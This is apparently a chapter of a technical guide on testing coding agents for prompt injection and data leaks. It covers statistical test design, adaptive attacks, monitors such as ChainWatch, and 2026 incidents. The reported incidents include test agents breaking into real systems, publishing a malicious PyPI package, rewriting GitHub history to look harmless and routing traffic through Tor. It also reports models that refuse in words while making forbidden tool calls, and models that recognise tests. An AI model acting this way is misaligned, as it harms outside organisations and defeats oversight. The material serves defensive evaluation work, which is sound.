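A team should test an agent with the exact model it will deploy. If the product switches between models automatically, as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork did, the team should test each one. It should also repeat the tests when the provider releases a new version, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 gave quite different results.

The same model can behave differently depending on how much reasoning it does before acting, which many models let the user choose. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes attacks on coding agents that controlled robot arms. With GPT-6 Astra, attacks succeeded 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. A tester who chose low effort to save money would have underestimated the risk at high effort.

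More reasoning doesn't always make a model easier to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Neither result gives a rule for other models, so it makes sense to test with the settings the team will use.

The harness also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple research harness and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) worked again. Some of that drop may be chance, because an attack that succeeded once can fail on a second try even in the same harness. But a team can't assume that a published attack success rate for its model applies to the product it uses.

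### What small models are good for

Cheap runs let researchers try many variations. The 460 trials in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* cost 36 cents in total. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 60% of the time when the injection was in the first tool result and never when it was in the fourth or fifth. Attacks on Claude Haiku failed in every position, so the pattern didn't carry over even to another inexpensive model. The experiment is still useful because it identifies the injection's position as something to vary when testing the deployed model.

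Open weights make comparisons cleaner. Xu and colleagues ran 929 attacks on each of their 15 models for every defence, or 13,935 attacked runs per defence. They kept the model files, attacks and randomness settings fixed, so a difference between two defences is unlikely to come from an unannounced model update.

A small model is also good for debugging the test itself. Before paying for runs on the deployed model, a team can use the small one to check that the injected text reaches the agent, that the user's task is possible, and that the sandbox blocks real network traffic.

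### Which results carry over to a larger model

A result from a small model is most likely to hold for a larger one when it doesn't depend on the model's choices, as when a tool contains harmful code. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) found that attacks hidden in code worked more consistently across models than attacks in visible text.

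Defences enforced by ordinary code carry over to larger models for a similar reason. Before the agent reads any outside text, Xu and colleagues' defence, CapLite, fixes the list of actions that change anything. Code then blocks any recipient, amount or web address that the user didn't state. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and larger models should have no way around the check either. But CapLite doesn't restrict the wording of an email or comment, so private data could still go into a message to a recipient the user named.

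The number of tasks that such a defence breaks is harder to predict from small models. CaMeL, the design described earlier that keeps outside text from steering the agent's actions, has the agent's model write a short program for each task. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of tasks without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger. A team that tried CaMeL on the smallest model might wrongly conclude that it breaks too many tasks.

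| Question | Does a small model's result carry over? |
|---|---|
| Does harmful code run when an agent calls a tool or opens a project? | Yes, if the harness is the same |
| Can data leave through a certain channel? | Yes if the small model gets data out, but a failure proves little |
| Does a rule enforced by code stop an action? | Usually |
| Does a defence that relies on the model's own judgement work? | No |
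| Will the agent obey injected text? | No, and the error can go either way |
| Can the agent complete a long attack? | No, a small model usually understates this |
| Does the model have a trained-in backdoor? | No, unless both models have the same poisoned source |

A tester can check whether a channel is open without using a model, by writing a short script that makes the tool calls an attacker would want. If the script can post a dummy password publicly, the channel is open. Using a script also keeps the tester from mistaking an agent's failure to make the right calls for a blocked channel.

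### What to record

A single attack success rate hides the difference between an agent that resisted and one that tried and failed. Testers should record how far each run got. For the bug-report attack on the date agent, the stages might be:

| Outcome | What the date agent did |
|---|---|
| Never reached | It didn't open the bug report |
| Not followed | It read the report and took no step towards the attacker's goal |
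| Attempted | It opened the settings file because the report told it to |
| Partly done | It wrote a reply containing the password, but the posting tool returned an error |
| Completed | The password appeared in a public comment |

Each run is recorded under the furthest stage it reached. Suppose a small model makes 100 runs, with 45 recorded as attempted, 15 as partly done and none as completed. The team should report that the agent acted on the injection in 60 runs. Reporting only the 0% completion rate would be accurate but misleading, since a more reliable model with the same tendency to obey could complete many of those attacks. A larger model may also obey more often, as o1 did than GPT-4o-mini, so 60% isn't an upper limit for it.

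The team can roughly estimate how often the deployed model could complete the attack's steps by giving it a harmless task with the same number and kind of steps. If the deployed model nearly always finishes that task, the small model's failures to complete the attack are no reassurance.

Partly completed attacks can also cause harm later. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* describes agents that saved an attacker's text to their memory or to a skill without completing the attack in that session. When the researchers started a fresh session with another trigger, some of the saved text worked without a new injection. A tester who wipes the agent's memory after each run and records only completed attacks would miss these delayed attacks.

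The results should include a separate column for whether the user's task succeeded. *SkillHarm* (2026) sorts runs into four groups by whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attack did. In its two types of attack, the agent still completed the user's task in 48.1% and 37.9% of successful attacks. Users are least likely to notice these attacks. Testers should examine the runs in which both failed for signs of incompetence.

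Scoring also has to check what the agent did with a tool, not just which tool it used. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a test that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 attacked runs by checking what the agent had sent and where, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

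The original version of the same test failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injected instructions but still counted those runs as attacks, and it reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for a small open model. In the corrected version, that model reached the injected text in 41 of 43 runs and never followed it, so its apparent weakness had come largely from the test. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, followed one of the 43. Shaw doesn't take the small model's zero as proof that it is robust, because the attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to it.

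A team that keeps the full transcript of every run, including the tool calls, their contents and the results, can find and correct such errors. It can later apply a better definition of success without repeating the runs.

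## Setting the number of runs and the test conditions

A team that tests the right model in the right harness still has to decide how many runs to make and under what conditions. Too few runs can miss a rare leak, and even many runs will miss a leak that the test conditions never trigger.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run of the date agent has the same unknown probability *p* of leaking data, and no run affects another. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the leak rate:

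(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were above this limit, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for early drug trials, where a side effect may not appear in a small group of patients.

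| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks this would allow in 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The limit is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that, in drug safety, using 3/*n* as the frequency of a side effect that no trial recorded can make the effect look more common than it is.

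If one of the *n* runs leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. A team that then fixes the cause has to start counting again, because the earlier clean runs tested a different agent.

The formula also assumes that the tester notices every leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a test detects only a share *d* of leaks, the limit becomes about 3/(*nd*). The judging model in the *INFUSE* benchmark missed 24 of 60 compromises in a sample with many difficult cases. If a judge detected only that 60% of leaks, the limit after 100 clean runs would be a leak rate of about 5%.

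Repeating the same few tasks usually adds less information than running new ones. Suppose a team runs ten tasks ten times each without a leak, and whether the agent leaks depends entirely on the task. The team then has only ten independent results, so the limit is 26% instead of 3%. The limit also applies only to the mix of tasks as a whole. After 300 clean runs spread evenly over ten kinds of task, it is 1% for the mix but about 10% for each kind.

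### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

In its July review, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of including at least one such run. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 70,000 runs.

These figures are right for another random draw from the same collection of tests, but they are of little use for judging any particular agent. Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. In all six, the agent was told it had no internet access, although it did, and was given no limits on where to look. In five, the agent had also got stuck on its intended target. Most of the 141,006 runs probably didn't combine these conditions.

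Suppose, for illustration, that only 141 of the runs met the conditions for the behaviour. The rate under those conditions would be 6 in 141, or about 4.3%, and roughly 70 runs that reproduced them would have a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. A million runs without those conditions might never show it. If a company's agents met them in a tenth of their tasks, its rate would be about one in 235, a hundred times the average in Anthropic's collection.

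The count also depended on which transcripts Anthropic searched. The company had missed some from runs with internet access, and later found a seventh affected run among them.

### The UK test

The UK AI Security Institute's test had far fewer runs but a much higher rate of unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (2.9%), and the five other models in none of their 44.

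The five other models had no affected runs in 44, but that is too few runs to show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one in 35. If all five had shared its observed rate, the chance of no affected runs in 44 would still be (34/35)⁴⁴, or about 28%. That rate is also very uncertain, since one event in 35 runs is consistent with any true rate from below 0.1% to about 15%. The five models averaged only about nine runs each, and nine unaffected runs can't rule out a rate of 25% for any one of them.

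The gap between these five models and Mythos 5 is much harder to attribute to chance. At Mythos 5's observed rate, all 44 runs would be clean in only about one of every 30,000 sets of 44.

All these calculations treat the runs as independent, but AISI reports that some agents used what earlier ones had left for them. One run could therefore make the next more likely to go wrong, so Mythos 5's nine affected runs are weaker evidence about its rate than nine independent ones would be. If some models received the faulty task instructions more often than others, that would also distort the comparison.

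A tester can prevent this by resetting everything between runs, including accounts and files outside the sandbox. If the deployed agents will share a memory or a repository, the team should test that setup separately and count each group of connected agents as one run.

### Conditions to vary

Anthropic acknowledges that before the incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution. Its tests now include such an exercise, and it is adding runs of thousands of turns and settings with several agents. For the date agent, a team could vary these conditions:

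| Condition | Usual version | Version to add |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | Ends after about 100 actions | Continues for 1,000 or more |
| Task | The agent can fix the bug | The fix requires changing a file the agent may not touch |
| Scope | The prompt lists what the agent may change | The prompt doesn't mention limits |
| Internet | None, as the prompt states | A simulated internet that the prompt says doesn't exist |
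| Credentials | None within reach | Decoys that look like working passwords |

**Run length.** The affected runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent worked on its permitted target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. A test that stopped at 1,000 actions would have recorded that run as clean. It would also have missed the malicious package on PyPI, although a reader of the transcript could have seen the plan by action 70. Ten runs of 100 actions can replace one of 1,000 only if the risk is the same at every action. The risk wasn't constant in the Opus 4.7 run, where the agent turned to the real company only after failing to find the flag on its permitted target.

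**Unsolvable tasks.** A test should include a solvable and an unsolvable version of the same task, since comparing the agent's behavior on the two shows how it responds to being stuck. The tester has to check that the solvable version is solvable, as AISI now plans to do for its own tests. Some runs should also give the agent a working way to report failure, if the product has one.

**Unclear scope.** Testers tend to write careful prompts, while users often type one line. When a prompt sets clear limits, the test measures whether the agent obeys them. Omitting those limits shows what the agent assumes it may do and is closer to how many people will use it.

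**Internet access.** The prompt's description of the network can differ from the actual network, as it did in all of Anthropic's incidents. The tester can vary them independently, using a simulated internet so that an agent that ignores the prompt can't reach anyone outside the test.

**Credentials.** The tester should use decoy passwords, because a working password would make the test realistic but could expose a real account. A decoy should open nothing, or only an empty account that records attempts to use it. Giving each run a different decoy lets the tester trace a leaked value to its run. The tester should identify the decoys in a list kept outside the sandbox, not in the passwords themselves, because a password containing the word "test" would reveal the trap.

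Two versions of each of the five conditions make 32 combinations, and running each combination 30 times takes 960 runs. If all the runs are clean, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.6% for any single version, such as unsolvable tasks, because half the runs include it. If a leak requires three particular versions together, only 120 runs include them and the limit is 2.5%. For one exact combination of all five, it is about 10%. Testing combinations is more informative than changing one condition at a time, because the 2026 incidents happened when several conditions coincided.

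### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who learns from the results. If no attack succeeds in a thousand runs against a fixed list of injected texts, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate of similar texts. But an attacker doesn't pick a text at random from the tester's list, and can keep revising one until it works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, using attack methods that improved with feedback. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. In one method, a language model repeatedly proposed changes to an attack, and a program kept the versions that scored best. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

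Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that rely on wording in the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search beat both in over 95% of cases. The failure rate of a defence that trains the model to ignore injected text rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that scan for attacks, the most resistant failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

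These percentages come from attackers who had large computing budgets, many attempts and, for some filters, access to the filter's confidence score, so they are not the chance that a single attempt works. An ordinary criminal may have much less, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. The study tested only defences that depend on a model's judgement, through prompts, training, filters or hidden checks, so the results don't show that an attacker could get past a rule that ordinary code enforces, such as a blocked network connection.

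A team can still start with a fixed list of attacks, which takes little effort to run and catches regressions when the model changes. It should then let people who know how the defence works try to beat it on the deployed agent, revising their attacks after each failure. The team should report the number of attempts, the time spent and what the attackers knew. If nobody succeeds, the team has learned roughly how much effort the defence withstood, but it can't calculate a leak rate from that.

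The attacker's goal also affects the measured risk. A planted request to send out a decoy password is a better test than a harmless one, such as a request to call a dummy tool, because it gives the model a reason to refuse. Testers often plant harmless requests so that nobody gets hurt, but a capable model may follow such a request because it is harmless, and the test would then overstate the risk.

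### Realism and real harm

An agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, and most tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of several kinds of standard test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It recognised the tests mostly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

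Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it during the task. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured rate may be too low or too high, so a tester can't correct for recognition by simply raising or lowering it. The model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its honesty, or attack more freely if it thinks its targets are fake. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but explained the people away as bots or actors. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this, because many of its training environments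 are simulations.

Williams and colleagues made their tests more like real use by taking real conversations, removing everything after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. In these tests, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

Agents are harder to test this way because their next step is often a tool call, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. With only basic information, the imitation fooled a judging model 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing, when the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool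 responses and read-only access to network services. A company with logs of its own coding agents could try the same approach, but an outside tester rarely has such records.

The incidents of 2026 show that realistic tests can harm outside systems if containment fails. Containment can fail even when the tester has isolated the test environment. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face's live systems.

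Tests can use realistic content without a real internet connection. The date agent can work on a copy of a real repository, install packages from a local copy of the registry and post to an imitation of the issue tracker. Before each batch of runs, a script should try every route out of the sandbox, since Anthropic says checking all internet paths could have helped prevent its incidents. Someone also has to be able to stop a run in progress. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on its fourth day, and staff isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI now plans to require a specific justification for internet access and to monitor tests as they run.

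### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Few teams can do 30,000 long runs, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a prompt gets a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording a yes-or-no result from one run. A prompt that gets a safe reply in one run may still get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. They then estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts than the one tested.

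The forecast extends a trend among the most dangerous prompts. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability exceeded by only one prompt in *n*, then −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if *Q*(100) is 1 in 10,000 and *Q*(1,000) is 1 in 1,000, then −log *Q* in base 10 falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 at 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their sample.

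In tests of whether Claude models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones and that nobody adapts to the model, so it is unsuitable for predicting a determined prompt injection attack.

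Measuring a tiny elicitation probability can take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce that number in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. Their method could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

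The same work shows that test results for one wording of a prompt can be a poor guide to results for another. For Phi-4, a small open model, a harmless-looking rewording of one request raised the estimated rate of harmful answers from less than one in a million to 19%. The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies from small models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to longer exchanges but didn't test that.

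Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested other methods on very small models, using events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of zero, while another method tended to overestimate the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing a method based on how harmful each kind of error would be. For a leak of live passwords, overestimating the probability is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

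*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends such estimates to models whose weights are private, including two frontier models, but it measured excessive use of computing resources, not leaks. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour. Such examples would show a team what to look for, but no method was both efficient and faithful to how the behaviour really occurs, even when a simple text pattern defined the behaviour.

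Replaying real conversations has the best record of predicting behaviour in actual use. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better than that assumption for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The method also can't find what its sample doesn't contain. An event that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

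For the date agent, the team can apply these ideas with little compute by sampling the risky decision repeatedly. They can save the transcript just after the agent has read a tainted bug report, have the deployed model choose its next action 1,000 times, and do the same for many different reports. Each sample requires only one action instead of a whole run, and reports that lead to a harmful choice even once in 1,000 samples are good candidates for full runs. A clean result covers only that decision, since the agent could still leak data later in the task.

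## Looking for leaks and backdoors in logs and live traffic

Tests cover only some of the situations an agent will meet, so a team also has to watch what the agent does in real use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For a coding agent, the evidence comes from several records, and a leak that is obvious in one can leave no trace in another.

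| Record | What a reviewer can find there | What a reviewer can't find there |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | What the agent told the user | What it did before answering |
| Visible reasoning | Plans and stated reasons, sometimes long before the action | Reasoning the model didn't write down |
| Tool calls and results | Which tools the agent used, what it sent and what came back | What the code inside a tool or package did |
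| Network traffic | Which outside servers the machine contacted, and when | The content of encrypted traffic, and what happens to the data afterwards |
| File changes | Edits to code, agent settings, skills and memory | Files that the agent only read |
| Published packages | What other people will install | Data that left by another channel |

If the date agent obeyed the tainted bug report, the log of its tool calls would contain the whole leak, including the settings file it opened and the public reply it posted. If the date library contained a backdoor instead, the log would show only that the agent ran the tests. The theft would happen inside that command, so a reviewer would need the network traffic to find it, as with the trojaned tools that ShieldNet detects.

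Checks of published packages can easily be too narrow. The Mythos 5 agent uploaded its package from an account it had opened itself, so a review of Anthropic's own releases would have missed it. A record of uploads leaving the test machine would have revealed it.

Some of these records may not exist. Narayan and colleagues point out that the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, so products that follow the standard may keep every call or none. Before deployment, a team should confirm that the harness saves each call with its full contents and result.

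The team should also copy the log to a place the agent can't edit. In the UK test, the agent rewrote its earlier activity on GitHub to look harmless, and malicious code with the developer's permissions could do the same to a log file on the laptop. Complete logs contain the passwords and customer data that passed through the tools, so whoever stores them has to protect them as carefully as the original data.

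### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

A model's visible reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In the PyPI case, a reader could have seen the plan more than 1,300 actions before the upload. But a model may not write down everything that affects its choice, and what it writes may be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the invalid justifications they found in Mythos 5 and other models could make monitoring harder.

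OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities weaken this record. Models that predicted text better before any further training could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could each increase a model's control over what it wrote. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

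The UK institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Small-model evaluations can also mislead because a weaker model may have to write out a plan that a stronger one can work out silently. A monitor that reads written reasoning could then do well in tests on the small model but miss the same behaviour in the deployed one.

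### A refusal beside a forbidden tool call

Users mostly read the final answer, which can contain a refusal even after the agent has done what it refuses to do. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted how often this happens. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, requests for protected data in fields such as finance, law and IT operations. Most requests used jailbreak techniques. The system prompt either told the model to check that a request was authorised before calling a tool, encouraged it to call tools freely, or did neither.

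All six models sometimes refused in their answer but made the forbidden call anyway. With safety instructions, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs where it refused.

This happens partly because an agent can call several tools before it writes its answer. It might retrieve a patient's records and then refuse to share them in its answer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes open-weight models that issued the tool call and then declined the request in words. If the call was a web request or a public comment, any data it contained has already left by the time the user reads the refusal.

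Cartagena and Teixeira generally counted any call to a tool that opened protected data, even if the data went no further, so these percentages are not leak rates. But some of GPT-5.2's runs came closer to a real leak. The answer replaced sensitive values with "[REDACTED]", while the tool call contained the actual values. Someone who read only the answer would have thought the agent had been careful.

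Chat tests have a related weakness. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched versions of each harmful request, with and without tools. For each model, they counted how many of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
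| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |

The gap didn't follow model size. Qwen3 14B refused almost as often in chat as the model five times its size, but its refusals carried over to tool use much less often. Command R's figure is low partly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

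Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They measured internal activity associated with refusing, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Weaker activity also predicted unsafe calls fairly well. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and mostly by making the model stop using the tool at all. So the activity may be a useful warning sign, but restoring it isn't a simple fix.

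### Why single steps look legitimate

A reviewer who reads the tool calls one at a time can approve every step of a leak. The date agent has good reason to open a settings file, which may specify the date format, and to reply to a bug report. The reviewer can spot the leak only by reading the calls together, in order, and seeing that the agent read a stranger's text, opened a private file, and then posted part of that file in public.

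ChainWatch, the design by Narayan and colleagues, checks such sequences. It is a proxy, a program between the agent and its MCP servers that reads every call and response. It would work in three steps:

1. It turns each call into 20 numbers. They describe the kind of action, how sensitive the contents look, whether the call carries data from an earlier one, the timing, and any signs of injected instructions in the response.
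2. It assigns the call to one of six stages of an attack: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) and exfiltration.
3. It applies five rules to the stages of the last ten calls.

The second step uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of unseen states from what they produce. Here the unseen states are the attack stages *s*₁, *s*₂, … and the observations are the sets of numbers *v*₁, *v*₂, … for each call. The probability of a particular sequence of stages together with the observed calls is

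π(*s*₁) *b*(*v*₁ | *s*₁) × *a*(*s*₁, *s*₂) *b*(*v*₂ | *s*₂) × *a*(*s*₂, *s*₃) *b*(*v*₃ | *s*₃) × …

where π is the probability of starting in a stage, *a* the probability of moving from one stage to the next, and *b* the probability that a stage produces such a call. The sequence with the highest probability is the best explanation of the session. This lets the same public reply count as routine after a harmless search and as exfiltration after an injected instruction.

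Two of the rules block the pending call. One applies when a network call carries data that the agent read up to five calls earlier, and the other when the agent changes a configuration late in a suspected attack. The other three rules only warn a person. In the bug-report attack, ChainWatch should label the report as injection, opening the settings file as escalation, and the public reply as exfiltration. It would then block the reply.

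Nobody has measured whether this works. Narayan and colleagues describe a design, not a working system, and say that no existing dataset has the labelled attack sequences needed to test it. Instead of running an experiment, they traced five known types of attack through the rules on paper, including a payment fraud and the theft of private code through a GitHub issue. They chose the transition probabilities and feature values themselves, so the exercise explains the design but is not evidence that it is accurate.

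One of the five examples doesn't fit ChainWatch's rules. In an attack that redirects a user's WhatsApp messages, the only rule that applies is the one for a sudden jump between stages. That rule issues a warning, which would have let the redirection through, but the example shows a critical alert, which blocks the call.

False alarms could be a serious problem with coding agents, which routinely read private files and send the results elsewhere. Even a normal commit to a private repository could match the read-then-send rule. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that another rule, for sensitive data that crosses several servers, might flag legitimate company work.

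The ten-call window is long enough for the documented attacks the design draws on, which took four to seven calls, but too short for an attack like the PyPI case, which had a long gap between plan and upload. ChainWatch also covers only MCP traffic, so it would miss a command that the agent runs in the harness's own shell.

### Ten bad sessions in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad sessions are rare. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, ten of which contain a leak or a planted backdoor. The monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9 of the 10 bad sessions and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 is real.

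In general, if a share *b* of sessions is bad, and the monitor catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. A monitor that caught all ten bad sessions would add only one real alert. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce false alerts from 10,000 to 100.

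At five minutes each, the original 10,000 alerts would take one person more than 800 hours to review. People under that load start to dismiss alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. A security team could easily make the same mistake with leak alerts.

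A second check helps, leaving about 8 real alerts and 100 false ones if it is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. But two language models that read the same transcript will often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller. A check on a different record, such as network traffic, is more likely to make independent errors.

Published false-flag rates also need to specify whether they are per session or per action. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand, a session has 100 actions, and the errors are independent, the monitor will flag 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of harmless sessions, even though its per-action rate is a tenth of the rate in the example.

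### How the 2026 cases came to light

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

PyPI's security systems were much faster, automatically removing the malicious package within an hour. But Anthropic learned only from the transcripts that one of its test agents had written the package.

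Anthropic's July search missed the incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 because the AI agent it relied on left out some runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, about seven months after the incident happened in January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of helper agents. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

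The first stage looked for internet access and passed on about 1.9% of the transcripts. This isn't a false-alarm rate, because a transcript with a public web address was a correct match even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The numbers also don't include how many harmless transcripts the second stage flagged, so nobody can calculate the whole search's false-alarm rate from them.

The wide search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 47%, because a search with that rate would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew by then what such an incident looked like, which may have made these four easier to find than an unfamiliar kind.

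AISI discovered the UK case on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change the agent had proposed on GitHub.

The alert came only on the fourth day and depended on the agent's unusual choice to use Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. A code change proposed over an ordinary connection would have looked much like normal development work and might not have set off an alert.

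In another case at the institute, an agent's outbound activity set off a security alert. A configuration error had made a cyber test impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts from transcript monitoring as a lower bound, because the monitor may miss some. Alerts from a separate system can catch some of the attempts the monitor misses.

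### Anthropic's tests of its monitors

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents to see whether the monitors would have helped. One was auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. If the classifier denies the action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the harness asks the user.

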